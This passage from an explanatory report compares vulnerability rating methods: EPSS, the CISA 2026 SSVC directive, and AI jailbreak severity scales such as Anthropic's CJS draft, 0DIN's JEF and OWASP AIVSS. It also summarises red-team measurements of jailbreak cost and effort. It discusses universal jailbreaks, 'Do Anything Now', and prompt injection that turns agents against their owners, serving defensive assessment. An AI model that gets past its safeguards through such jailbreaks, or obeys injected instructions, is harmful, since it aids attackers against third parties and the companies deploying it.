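| EPSS probability of 10% or more | 3,735 | 2,435 (65%) | 63% |

The CVSS rule did slightly better than chance, since 4% of the flaws it selected were exploited, compared with 2.8% of all flaws. The EPSS rule missed more of the exploited flaws but needed less than a twentieth of the work. Resilient Cyber reports that EPSS with a lower threshold can match the coverage of a CVSS-based strategy with one-eighth of the effort. A fourth version of EPSS followed in March 2025.

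EPSS has an advantage in such a comparison because it is trained and tested on the same kind of attack records. Many of the flaws exploited in a given month were also under attack the month before, which makes them easy to predict, and attacks that no sensor recognises are recorded as no attack. EPSS has no direct input for attacker skill, but it reflects reproduction skill indirectly because it uses the presence of exploit code in public archives and hacking tools. Such a model needs thousands of recorded attacks to learn from, so it is hard to build a similar one for new kinds of flaw.

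### Decision trees and the 2026 patching directive

With Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), an analyst chooses an action by answering a few questions in order, without calculating a score. In the version that CISA (2022) adopted, the questions cover whether attackers are already exploiting the flaw, whether they could automate the attack, how much control they would gain, and how much the attack could harm essential services and the public. The actions are "track", "track*" (watch more closely), "attend" (fix sooner than usual) and "act" (fix as soon as possible).

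Skill matters in judging whether an attacker can reliably automate four steps: finding targets, preparing the attack, delivering it and triggering the flaw. CISA says the answer represents "the ease and speed" with which someone can cause attacks, and that it is influenced by factors including the attack's complexity and the code an attacker would have to write. This answer alone can change the outcome. If attackers are exploiting a flaw that gives them partial control of a moderately important system, the action changes from "track" to "attend" if they can automate the attack.

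An analyst needs only a plausible sketch of how a program could carry out all four steps to answer yes. CERT/CC's *Automatable (SSVC)* gives typical reasons for answering no: attackers can't find the vulnerable systems by scanning, a person has to tailor the attack to each target, common network settings block delivery, or default defences make the exploit unreliable. One effective barrier is enough to justify a no. If analysts know nothing about whether the steps can be automated, CERT/CC's *Gathering Information about Automatable* recommends assuming yes.

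CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), a binding directive issued to civilian federal agencies in June 2026, uses this method to set deadlines for fixing flaws. The deadlines depend on four yes-or-no questions. The one on automation reads: "Is an adversary able to automate all the steps necessary to exploit the vulnerability?" The others cover whether the affected system is exposed to the public internet, whether the flaw is in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, and whether an attacker would gain total rather than partial control. CISA said it acted because attackers' use of AI may leave defenders less time between a patch's release and the first attacks. Agencies must meet the deadlines from 7 December 2026, according to FedRAMP (2026), the government's security programme for cloud services.

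CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* sets out all 16 combinations. Arranged in pairs that differ only in automation, they look like this:

| Known exploited | Exposed | Control gained | Deadline if not automatable | Deadline if automatable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No | No | Partial | Next upgrade | 60 days |
| No | No | Total | Next upgrade | 60 days |
| No | Yes | Partial | 60 days | 14 days |
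| No | Yes | Total | 14 days | 3 days |
| Yes | No | Partial | 14 days | 14 days |
| Yes | No | Total | 14 days | 3 days, plus a check for intruders |
| Yes | Yes | Partial | 14 days | 3 days |
| Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days, plus a check for intruders | 3 days, plus a check for intruders |

Automation and internet exposure each shorten the deadline in six of the eight pairs, known exploitation in seven, and the degree of control in only four. By this count, how easily an attack can be repeated matters more often than how much control one attack gives. CVSS reverses this order, because its Automatable metric, which CERT/CC intends to be interchangeable with SSVC's, never changes the score.

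The deadlines can also change. An agency gets more time if it takes a system off the internet, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy, and less if the flaw is added to the catalogue. In a trial at one large agency, CISA found that only 1% of flaws fell into the three-day group and more than 60% could wait for the next upgrade, according to *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026), a page by Tenable, which sells scanning software. Results could be quite different at an agency with more systems on the internet.

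The 2022 tree had a separate answer for flaws with public demonstration code but no known attacks, which made attacker skill more visible than it is in the directive. The security company Securin notes that the directive counts such code only as evidence that an attack could be automated. So if someone publishes simple instructions for an attack that a person has to carry out by hand, the deadline doesn't change until CISA confirms an attack and lists the flaw. This is odd, because Allodi and Massacci found that public code was a much better warning sign than a high score.

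### Is automatability a better variable than skill?

Whether an exploit can be automated is probably a better guide than attacker skill for deciding which software to patch first. An analyst can examine an exploit and argue about whether a program could run it, without guessing who the attackers are or how much they know. CISA publishes an answer for every catalogued flaw, so agencies don't have to work it out themselves. Automation also affects two terms of expected harm, because it lets each attacker make far more attempts and, if someone shares the program, adds attackers who have no skill.

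CVSS already contains much of the information needed to judge whether a flaw is automatable. VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, marks a flaw as automatable if an attacker can reach it over a network with low complexity, no account and no help from a user, unless it involves memory corruption. This is a rule of thumb, and CERT/CC wants analysts to think through each step instead. But it suggests that the directive improves on a base score less by adding new information about ease than by giving the existing information more weight and taking exposure and known attacks into account.

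An exploit's automatability doesn't always reflect how much skill it requires. The ballpoint pen trick needed almost no skill, but an analyst would have to rate it as not automatable because a thief had to walk up to every bicycle. Automatability therefore understates how many people could carry out that kind of attack. Another exploit may take a team of experts months to build and then run against thousands of computers without supervision. An analyst would rate it as automatable from the start, even while only the experts have it, so automatability overstates how many people could attack until others get the program.

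The CISA directive is also a poor guide to the risk from patient, skilled intruders. It lets agencies wait until the next upgrade to fix a flaw that gives total control of an internal system, if nobody is known to have exploited the flaw and the attack needs human direction. An expert who is already inside the network could use the flaw in the meantime. Kevin Greene of the security company BeyondTrust made a related criticism in SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*. He welcomed the move away from CVSS but objected that the directive ignores whether a flawed component lies on a path to more powerful accounts.

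A yes or no answer may suggest more certainty than the data supports. *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, warns that information on automation may be incomplete or hard for an organisation to verify. A wrong answer can cause problems either way, by cutting a 60-day deadline to 14 days or by postponing a repair until the next upgrade.

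The variable would barely distinguish one jailbreak from another. The answer would nearly always be yes, because attackers don't have to search for a chatbot that anyone can open in a browser, and a short program can send it any text. The four steps also end when the exploit succeeds, which for a jailbreak is when the model gives its answer, so the variable leaves out subject skill.

AI may be eroding the distinction for ordinary software too. One standard reason for answering no is that a person has to direct the attack on each target, but an AI agent may be able to do that instead. Cybersecurity Dive reports that AI is already making it easier for hackers to automate attacks. FIRST still defines an attacker as a human, but its metric depends on what software can do without one, so the answer can change from no to yes without the flaw itself changing. FedRAMP now requires cloud providers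 to assume that exploits are automatable unless they have evidence to the contrary. If most answers become yes, the question will no longer help people decide what to fix first, and they will have to rely on exposure, known attacks and impact.

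## Severity scales for AI jailbreaks

Methods for rating software flaws don't transfer easily to jailbreaks. Nearly every jailbreak would count as automatable, and a CVSS base score leaves out most of what makes one jailbreak easier to use than another. Several groups have therefore proposed AI-specific scales. In July 2026, weeks after a reported jailbreak led to the withdrawal of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic published an early draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Anthropic's Glasswing programme are helping to develop it. Anthropic wants a shared standard so that developers can sort new findings by urgency, launch very capable models more safely and describe risks to governments in consistent terms.

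CJS covers only hacking, so it can't rate a jailbreak that gets a model to help with a biological weapon. Anthropic also excludes tricks that only make a model reveal its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), which the company publishes anyway.

### How the CJS draft works

An analyst scores a jailbreak on four axes, adds up the points and converts the total into one of five levels. Two of the axes, capability gain and breadth, describe what an attacker gets from the jailbreak, and the other two, ease of weaponization and discoverability, describe how quickly it could become a real problem.

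| Axis | What the analyst asks | Low end | High end | Part of the skill floor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capability gain | How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond existing tools? | 0: no further | 4: expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences | Subject skill |
| Breadth | On how many targets, tasks or types of attack does it work? | 0: a single vulnerability | Many different ones | None |
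| Ease of weaponization | How much effort and prompting skill does it take to get from the recipe to a working attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | One prompt, or one or two tries | Reproduction skill |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain the recipe? | 0: months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public, or so easy to find that it might as well be | Discovery skill, along with secrecy |

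*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) also describes a middle step for discoverability, which covers techniques that professional testers could find with standard effort.

The analyst scores capability gain first. If it is zero, the analyst stops there and assigns the lowest level, however broad, easy or well known the jailbreak is. Fable 5's classifiers are deliberately broad and block a good deal of harmless work. Without this rule, a jailbreak that unlocked only that work could get a higher score for being simple and well known.

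If there is some gain, the sum of the four scores determines a level: CJS-0 (none, or "informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below it. If "several" means four, one CJS-4 jailbreak is as serious as 16 CJS-2 jailbreaks.

Analysts may then raise the level if they think the points understate the danger, but they may not lower it. Anthropic gives some possible reasons for raising it:

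- The jailbreak has produced something that demands a response by itself, such as a new and hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software. This applies even if the technique is narrow or unreliable.
- The developer has no quick fix, because the jailbreak exploits a fundamental capability of the model.
- Attackers could combine the jailbreak with others that the developer has not yet fixed, and the combination is much worse.

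### Where attacker skill enters the score

Ease of weaponization mostly reflects reproduction skill. The analyst assumes that the attacker already has the recipe, and considers skill with language models but not skill at hacking. The axis also covers effort. In Anthropic's first outline of the scale, which Resilient Cyber quotes, a jailbreak that takes many retries scores low. But a beginner can use a simple program to send the same text a hundred times, so such a jailbreak may be tedious but require little skill. The retries matter more if they get the attacker's account banned.

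A jailbreak scores higher on capability gain when its output is good enough that an attacker needs less subject skill to separate useful results from false alarms.

However, Anthropic also tells analysts to ask whether the output is useful to experts "and not only novices", which can have the opposite effect on the score. Public exploit frameworks, which are collections of ready-made attacks, take some training to use. A jailbroken chatbot that ran the same attacks on request would help a beginner a great deal but add almost nothing for an expert, so an analyst who compares it with what experts already have would give it a low score. Mitchell interprets the draft more broadly, so that a jailbreak can also count as severe if it "materially reduces the expertise, time or resources" that a harmful task needs, and the same chatbot could then score high.

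The better reading depends on who does the damage. If experts cause most of it, as in the unequal-harm version of the earlier example, help for novices should score few points. If a finished attack does the same damage whoever runs it, the number of new attackers matters most, and an axis focused on experts would miss the jailbreak's main effect.

Finished attack code may also raise a jailbreak's score on two axes. It increases capability gain, because the attacker no longer has to supply expert judgement, and it can increase ease of weaponization, because the model has done more of the work. Two analysts who disagree about whether to count it on both axes could assign different levels.

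The breadth of a jailbreak affects how much skill an attack requires, although it doesn't measure skill directly. Many attacks involve several steps, such as finding a way in, gaining control and removing data. A broad jailbreak may help with all of them, while a narrow one leaves the attacker to do the other steps without help. An early broad jailbreak was "Do Anything Now", a text that people added to their requests in the first months of ChatGPT. According to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, it worked with almost any forbidden request. It was also public and only had to be pasted in, so people needed little skill to use it.

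The same jailbreak can fit both ends of the discoverability axis. Suppose a trusted researcher finds a one-sentence jailbreak and reports it privately. Its secrecy suggests a score of 0, but it may be so easy to find that it should get the maximum score, as if it were public. The expected-harm formula supports the higher score because expected harm depends on how soon attackers will have the sentence, and others can think of it even if the researcher keeps it secret.

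### Anthropic's examples

Anthropic's draft includes hypothetical and historical cases. Mitchell reports that the draft gives the top rating, CJS-4, to a publicly shared prompt that turns off a model's safety behaviour for many kinds of attack. The draft gives the bottom rating, CJS-0, to an example of SQL injection taken from common tutorials. SQL injection is an old method of attacking websites by typing database commands into a form. Any beginner can get a model to repeat a tutorial, but they gain nothing that a web search wouldn't provide.

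Three related examples concern Log4Shell, a flaw in a free logging component that much business software used. The flaw, which became public in December 2021, let attackers run their own code on other people's servers. In each example, Anthropic imagines that a jailbroken model finds the flaw. Two are set in December 2021 and assume that no other tool or model could have found it then, so the jailbreak rates as more severe. In the third, a present-day model finds it. Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero and the level falls to CJS-0, even though the model does the same thing as in the other two examples.

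A CJS level therefore needs a date. The rule against lowering a level doesn't prevent this kind of fall, because an analyst who rescores the jailbreak later starts from a new baseline. Public tools and models improve every few months, so a developer that never repeated its assessments would soon have outdated levels, most of them too high. A level can also become too low if someone publishes the recipe.

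The moving baseline makes sense for decisions about a single model. If attackers can get the same help elsewhere, fixing one jailbreak or withdrawing one model prevents little harm. Anthropic applies the same logic to Fable 5's classifiers. It wants them to block searches for flaws that other widely available models can't find, and to allow many searches for flaws that those models can find, since defenders need to find those flaws too.

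Rating a jailbreak by what it adds to attackers' existing options works less well for the industry as a whole. Suppose two companies release equally capable models in the same week, and the same sentence jailbreaks both. Each company could argue that the jailbreak of its model adds nothing, because attackers could use the other company's model. Both would report CJS-0, although the two releases together had given attackers a new capability. To avoid this, analysts could measure every model against the tools that existed before either release, or give a single rating to a jailbreak that works on several models.

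### Does adding the points give the right order?

Two invented jailbreaks show how well the sum of the four scores reflects expected harm. To keep the arithmetic simple, the examples use a 0 to 4 scale for all four axes, as Anthropic's draft does for capability gain.

The first jailbreak is a publicly known sentence that makes a model slightly more useful to attackers than free scanners. It scores 1 for capability gain, 3 for breadth, 4 for ease of weaponization and 4 for discoverability, for a total of 12. The second takes a specialist weeks to reproduce, and a trusted reporter is keeping it secret, but it yields attacks that even experts couldn't have devised. It scores 4, 3, 1 and 0 on the same measures, for a total of 8. The sum therefore ranks the easy, minor jailbreak four points above the hard, severe one.

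The expected-harm formula needs more information. The table uses the same groups of people as the earlier worked example and counts only the harm that the jailbreak adds. The numbers are again invented.

| | Easy and minor | Hard and severe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People able to use it | 1,051,000 | 1,000 |
| Chance that attackers have the recipe | 100% | 10% |
| Share who try each year | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
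| Added chance of success per attempt | 1% | 50% |
| Harm per success | 1 unit | 1,000 units |
| Added harm per year | About 1 unit | 5 units |

By this calculation the hard jailbreak is about five times worse, so the sum ranks the two jailbreaks in the wrong order. If a successful attack with the hard jailbreak did 100 units of harm instead of 1,000, the added harm would be only 0.5 units a year, and the sum's ranking would be right. The sum is the same in both cases because the hard jailbreak has the highest possible score for capability gain in each.

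Adding the scores doesn't itself cause the mistake, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the quantities they represent. If every point stood for three times as much expected harm, a jailbreak with two more points than another would have nine times the expected harm, whichever axes the points came from. Anthropic describes the scale as logarithmic in spirit, so adding points is the natural counterpart of multiplying the underlying quantities.

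But a plain sum gives the right order reliably only if a point stands for the same multiple on every axis, and in this example it doesn't:

- The jailbreaks differ by three points on capability gain. These represent 50 times the chance of success and 1,000 times the harm, a factor of 50,000, or about 37 per point.
- They also differ by three points on ease of weaponization, which represent about 1,000 times as many people, or 10 per point.
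- They differ by four points on discoverability, which represent only a tenfold difference in the chance that attackers have the recipe, or a little less than 2 per point.

With these numbers, a point of capability gain should count about one and a half times as much as a point of ease and six times as much as a point of discoverability. Different assumptions would give different weights, but the method would still be to estimate how much expected harm varies between the two ends of each axis and give more points to the axes where it varies most.

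The rule that stops the scoring at zero gain is consistent with treating harm as a product. If a jailbreak adds nothing to what attackers already have, its added harm is zero however many people use it. A product would be zero automatically, but a sum needs a special rule. The other axes don't need one because a score of 0 on them means a low value rather than none. A secret can leak, a specialist can reproduce a difficult jailbreak, and a jailbreak that works on only one vulnerability can still do damage.

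This is also why multiplying the points would be a mistake. The easy jailbreak would get 1 × 3 × 4 × 4 = 48. The hard one would get 4 × 3 × 1 × 0 = 0, the same as a jailbreak that does nothing, because the person who reported it is keeping it secret for now.

The stopping rule can turn a small change in capability gain into a large change in severity, though. The easy jailbreak scores 12 points out of 16 as long as it is slightly better than free scanners, but it drops to CJS-0 if the scanners become as good. The most important judgement is then whether the gain is zero or small, which is also where analysts are most likely to disagree. A separate cap would make the drop smaller, for example by keeping any jailbreak with a capability gain of 1 at CJS-2 or below.

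Anthropic's rule lets analysts raise a jailbreak's level but not lower it, so it can correct only one of the two errors. An analyst could raise the hard jailbreak's level if, for instance, it had exposed a critical flaw in widely used software. The easy jailbreak's level has to stand, so a developer that follows the scale might spend its time on a well-known but nearly harmless prompt. The argument for accepting this drawback is that a company has commercial reasons to push for a lower rating and few to push for a higher one.

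A committee could also have specialists rank groups of jailbreaks directly instead of adding or multiplying scores, as FIRST did with software flaws for CVSS 4.0. Four axes with five values each give only 625 combinations to group and rank. The specialists would still be guessing about harm, but they could put a hard, severe jailbreak above an easy, minor one without finding weights that work for every case.

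### A score for reach and fidelity

0DIN, which pays researchers for reports of AI vulnerabilities, uses a different scale, the Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF). According to 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, the score is a weighted sum of four terms:

> JEF score = 2.5 × vendors + 1.5 × models + 3 × subjects + 3 × fidelity

The first two terms measure the jailbreak's breadth across vendors and models, and the third measures its flexibility across subjects. Fidelity is how closely the output matches the forbidden content. The weights add up to 10, the highest possible score, so each term works as a fraction between 0 and 1. A jailbreak that gets 0.6 for vendors, 0.5 for models, 1 for subjects and 0.8 for fidelity scores 1.5 + 0.75 + 3 + 2.4 = 7.65.

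The score would be the same whether the jailbreak was one sentence or took an expert a month to reproduce, and publication would not change it. None of the four terms covers discovery skill or reproduction skill, and fidelity relates only loosely to subject skill. *JEF Framework Expansion* (Thal, 2026) describes fidelity as a mark from 0 to 100 for how much prohibited content the model produces. In at least one module, software calculates the mark by looking for signs of particular production steps and for numerical settings. An answer can contain all of these and still have mistakes that only a specialist would notice.

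The formula also has no term for how much damage the content could do. Thal lists modules on illegal drugs, chemical and biological threats, genetic manipulation and copyright. If the other terms are equal, a model that reproduces 80% of a copyrighted text adds as much to the score as one that gives 80% of the instructions for a chemical weapon. This is less of a problem for a jailbreak that works on every subject, since it would produce both.

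0DIN's score doesn't depend on guesses about attackers. Researchers can test their own results before they submit them, and the bounty programme accepts answers that score at least 70%. A formula like this is well suited to deciding whom to pay but less useful for deciding what to fix first, because it doesn't measure how many people could use the jailbreak or what they would gain.

JEF and CJS can move in opposite directions. If the jailbreak in the example worked on every model from every vendor, its JEF score would rise from 7.65 to 9.4. Its capability gain on the CJS scale could fall, because an attacker who can get the same help from many other models gains little from any one of them. Both results make sense, since 0DIN is rating a technique that threatens the whole industry, while a developer using CJS wants to know how much its own model adds to an attacker's capability.

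### OWASP's system for AI vulnerabilities

OWASP, which created the web developers' rating method described earlier, is developing an AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). It had reached version 0.8 by July 2026, according to Resilient Cyber. Unlike the jailbreak scales, AIVSS also covers model manipulation, poisoned training data and agents that pursue the wrong goals. Its initial focus is OWASP's list of core risks for AI agents. Like CVSS, it has a numerical score, exploitability factors and an online calculator. The project has also adopted parts of SSVC's decision-tree method.

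In the jailbreaks that CJS rates, the attacker is usually the user, who wants the model's help against somebody else. In many of the failures on OWASP's list, the attacker turns a company's own agent against the company, for example by hiding instructions in a document the agent will read. The attacker's skill matters in both cases, but the damage in the second depends largely on what the company lets its agent do. A single score for both kinds of failure would have to combine quite different information.

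### The Frontier Model Forum's proposal

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, proposed a rating system modelled on CVSS. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, says the system grades capability gains, scope and ease of deployment. These closely match capability gain, breadth and ease of weaponization in Anthropic's draft. The draft also includes discoverability, which Ferreira's list omits, but the list comes from a headline, so the Forum may still grade it.

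There are good reasons to drop discoverability from the total. The easy jailbreak and the hard one in the example above would then tie at 8 points, which is closer to the order the formula gives, though it still doesn't match. The rating would also stay the same when someone publishes the jailbreak, as a CVSS base score does. And it would avoid the objection critics made to DREAD, that a flaw should not get a lower rating for being obscure.

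But a developer still needs to know how discoverable a jailbreak is. If two jailbreaks are equally harmful and equally easy to use, and attackers already have one of them, the developer should fix that one first. It would be better to report discoverability next to the severity level than to ignore it. People who rely on the rating need to see discoverability separately because it is the one axis that a single forum post can move from the bottom to the top.

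The Forum's backing for a shared severity scale could make it easier for companies to compare their findings. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) notes that every member has published a framework that names advanced cyber threats as a key risk. These frameworks call for extra safeguards when a model could enable serious harm without them. A jailbreak gets past some of those safeguards, and a shared scale would let members describe in the same terms how much protection has been lost.

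### Criticism of self-grading

Anthropic's scale allows a developer to grade the jailbreaks of its own models. Resilient Cyber compares this to software makers running the system that scores their own flaws, as some do, and expects similar doubts about credibility. Researchers who report jailbreaks already complain about a lack of independent judgement. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave writes that developers listen to reports but dispute their severity, set their own timetables for fixes and don't promise to act. Gleave leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many developers before release, and so has better access than most researchers.

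Developers do have information that outsiders lack. Only they can see all of a model's unfixed jailbreaks, which an analyst needs to know to judge whether a new one can be combined with them. They can also see from their logs whether anyone is using a jailbreak. People who report jailbreaks aren't neutral either, since a high rating may bring them a larger payment or more publicity.

The rule against lowering a level stops a company from calculating a high total and then assigning a lower level, but it doesn't protect the scores that go into the total. A company that wants a low level can still score the capability gain as zero, which ends the scoring. Outsiders who know the recipe can check that particular score by trying the same task on other public models. They would need the four separate scores as well as the final level to see where they disagree, so a developer that published only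 the level would make its ratings much harder to challenge.

Resilient Cyber suggests that the scale should move to an organisation such as OWASP, the Cloud Security Alliance or the Coalition for Secure AI, and considers AIVSS the most natural choice. The newsletter's author is a founding member of AIVSS. Its founding members also include representatives of Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, but they work alongside people from government bodies such as NIST and CISA. The Frontier Model Forum is less independent, because its members are the companies whose models need rating. A shared industry scale might stop one developer from setting itself lenient rules, but developers as a group would still be open to the charge of judging their own products.

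Moving the scale would also not settle who applies it. An independent body could write the rules and leave the scoring to developers, or it could score the most serious cases itself. Outside scoring would take longer and require more people to know the method while it still works. If an easy jailbreak leaked, people with no skill could use it immediately, so a developer has a real reason to keep the group of graders small.

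### The missing context

Resilient Cyber's other main criticism is that Anthropic's axes leave out where the model is running. The same jailbreak is far more dangerous in an agent that can change a company's live systems than in a customer service chatbot. The newsletter says ratings should account for what the model can access, what it can do without approval and what would happen if someone misused it.

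One reply is that a general rating can't include details that differ from one customer to the next. CVSS leaves them to each organisation, and CJS could do the same. Resilient Cyber accepts the comparison but argues that most organisations never adjusted their CVSS scores and probably won't adjust their jailbreak ratings either.

The criticism is strongest when attackers turn somebody else's agent against its owner. When they use a model on their own account to attack a third party, the relevant context is the tools they have connected to the model and the developer's ability to catch them, not the victim's chatbot. Anthropic uses monitoring and access limits as well as classifiers, but none of the four axes covers how likely these are to stop an attacker whose jailbreak has worked. A one-sentence jailbreak that gets most accounts suspended within an hour could get the same score as one that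 leaves no trace, although it is less dangerous. Novices may also be worse than experts at avoiding detection. If so, monitoring removes some of the extra attackers that an easy jailbreak brings in, and a rating that ignores monitoring would overstate how much the low skill requirement adds to the harm.

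## Measuring the skill that a jailbreak needs

An analyst who rates a jailbreak on the CJS scale has to judge how much effort and prompting skill it takes. Nobody can measure skill directly, so testers record things they can count, such as the hours an expert needs for a first success, the money a search costs, the number of attempts, or the success rates of different kinds of attacker. Each depends partly on skill and partly on something else, usually patience, tools or luck.

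### Expert hours

The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the UK government's AI Security Institute, compares how long the institute took to find a universal jailbreak for each of two leading systems released six months apart. Each jailbreak had to get the system to answer forbidden questions about biology. An expert needed 10 minutes for the older system and more than seven hours for the newer one, about 40 times as long.

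The two times measure different skills, though. The 10 minutes on the older system mostly reflect reproduction skill, because the expert looked up a public weakness and applied it. On the newer system, the institute had to develop a new jailbreak, so the seven hours mostly reflect discovery skill. The institute expects that a novice would take far longer to develop a similar attack, but gives no measurement.

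Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team (the staff who pose as attackers), called attack time "a pretty rough metric" in *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), a conference talk. One number per model also leaves out differences between subjects. For one model, the team needed about five hours to get answers about biological misuse but only about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Among the latest models from different companies, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. Davies attributed these differences mainly to how much each company had invested in protecting particular subjects.

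More recently, the same team got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). This may mean some companies now protect against hacking requests about as well as they did against biological ones in 2025, but it is a single result.

A count of expert hours leaves out the expert's years of training and the tools the expert already has. In another test The Star describes, the team used a custom program to send thousands of prompts to a model until its safeguards failed. Someone without such a program would need more time or skill, and someone given a copy would need less of both.

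The tools also change from year to year. Davies said that whenever defenders make progress, the red team develops more sophisticated attacks. A jailbreak that took seven hours with the tools of 2025 might have taken weeks with those of 2023, so comparing times across years probably understates how much the safeguards have improved. The time with current tools is still the right measure for estimating risk, as long as attackers have similar tools.

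### Prizes for breaking a safeguard

In the trial behind Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* paper, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to break a prototype of the classifiers, for a prize of up to $15,000. Nobody found a single jailbreak that got full answers to all ten forbidden questions. In February 2025 the company put a newer version online and challenged the public to get past it on eight questions. Participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours and sent about 300,000 messages. Four of them got through all eight questions, one with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid out $55,000.

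The universal jailbreak took less than 3,700 hours of work, because that total includes the time of everyone who failed. In the earlier trial, the average participant spent about 16 hours. The winner of the public challenge may have spent a few dozen hours, and another attacker of the same ability would need only about that long. The collective total is more useful for estimating how soon somebody in a large crowd will succeed.

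An unclaimed prize is also hard to interpret. It shows that the entrants couldn't win it, but someone with a working jailbreak may have stayed away because the jailbreak was worth more than $15,000 to them, or because they didn't want Anthropic to fix the flaw.

### FAR.AI's price for a jailbreak

FAR.AI, the non-profit that Gleave leads, measures the difficulty of a jailbreak in dollars. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) describe a test from June and July 2026 in *AI Security Leaderboard*. They assembled 67 techniques, most of them adapted from papers, code archives and internet forums. These can be combined in more than 100 million ways. They tried 1,500 combinations on each of four leading models. A program picked 1,000 at random, and one experienced red-teamer chose the other 500, using knowledge of what tends to work.

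The requests covered five subjects: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and hacking. Timm and colleagues first tested each combination on eight harmful requests per subject. They tested combinations that worked on at least half of these on 24 more, and those that passed this second round on the full set of 72. They called a jailbreak universal if it worked on at least 75% of the full set in at least one subject. This is a fairly narrow use of the word, since a jailbreak that works only for explosives would qualify.

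| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one by random search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

Both searches used the same techniques, models and pass mark, so the difference in their results comes mostly from what the red-teamer knew and is an unusually direct measure of the value of prompting skill. The raw counts understate this difference because the expert had half as many tries. The expert's success rate was about 12 times that of random choice against Grok 4.5 and 26 times against Gemini 3.1 Pro. Someone choosing at random would need to try about 16 combinations to find a universal jailbreak on Grok 4.5 and about 56 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, while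 the expert would need one or two on either model.

However, that skill is worth very little money against these two models, because an attacker who lacks it can spend $58 or $278 on a random search instead. Skill would matter most against a model on which random search fails but an expert succeeds, and none of the four models was like that overall. The two searches tended to do well on the same subjects and models, with a rank correlation of 0.93. Timm and colleagues infer that the expert attacked the same weak points more efficiently rather than finding different ones.

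The test probably understates what a determined expert could do. The red-teamer had to spread the 500 combinations evenly over 23 basic approaches, did not tailor them to a particular model, and could not adjust them after seeing the answers. The test also can't measure how much experts differ, because only one person chose the combinations.

The random search also required expertise. FAR.AI's specialists had built the software that combines the public techniques, and had rewritten those techniques because developers tend to block exact copies of well-known prompts. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's launch post, notes that a person could find the building blocks of some of the successful jailbreaks in about 15 minutes. Turning them into a working toolkit takes longer. The $58 is therefore what a beginner might pay after getting the toolkit from somebody else.

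### What the dollar figure includes

The prices in the table are averages: what the search cost, divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. A real attacker needs only one and has to check that it is reliable. Timm and colleagues estimate this attacker's cost separately, roughly as follows:

> Cost = price per attempt × combinations tried before a success × attempts per combination

They also adjust for near-duplicates, since ten variations on one idea are harder to find by chance than ten unrelated ideas. They assume the attacker tries each combination on eight requests, discards it if it fails on more than half, and tests the rest on about 100. On this basis, a universal jailbreak costs between $102 and $206 for Grok 4.5, depending on the subject, and between $307 and $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These figures exclude biology, where random search found nothing for either model.

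An attacker who skipped the quick check and ran every combination through the full test would spend about 5 to 11 times as much. So organising a search sensibly is also a skill, though an ordinary one unrelated to clever prompting.

The price depends heavily on the definition. For hacking with Grok 4.5, the launch post gives $24, compared with $206 for the attacker who confirms that the jailbreak works. The models ranked in the same order under every set of assumptions that Timm and colleagues tried, so the figures are more trustworthy as comparisons than as prices.

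They also cover only the developer's usage fees, not the cost of replacing accounts that the developer suspends. For a closely monitored model, replacing accounts could cost more than the search itself.

The price is also a poor measure of subject skill, because an AI grader judged whether each answer was specific and relevant, but nobody checked whether following it would work. In a sample that people had labelled, the grader missed about 24% of the successful jailbreaks and counted about 2% of the failures as successes, so the true number of jailbreaks is probably higher than the table shows.

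### Newer rankings

Developers change their safeguards often, and the July results may already be out of date for Grok. When the security company F5 (2026) added new models to its index in August, Claude Fable 5 entered at the top and Grok 4.5 at the bottom, which agrees with FAR.AI's results. But F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* now rank a later version, Grok 4.7, third. F5 uses different tests, so FAR.AI's search might still succeed against the newer model.

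A new model can also have very weak safeguards. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026), in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, report that the model gave harmful help for 0.3% of direct requests, but for up to 99.4% of requests when they used one short text that worked for every subject they tested. Anyone who has that text and suitable access needs almost no reproduction skill.

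At the low-skill end, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index on 1 December that includes a test of whether models keep refusing harmful requests when attackers use common jailbreak techniques. The company calls the index a starting point and plans to add more sophisticated attacks. A good score therefore suggests that a model can withstand a beginner with a few well-known tricks, but it is little evidence that the model can withstand a specialist.

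### Counting attempts

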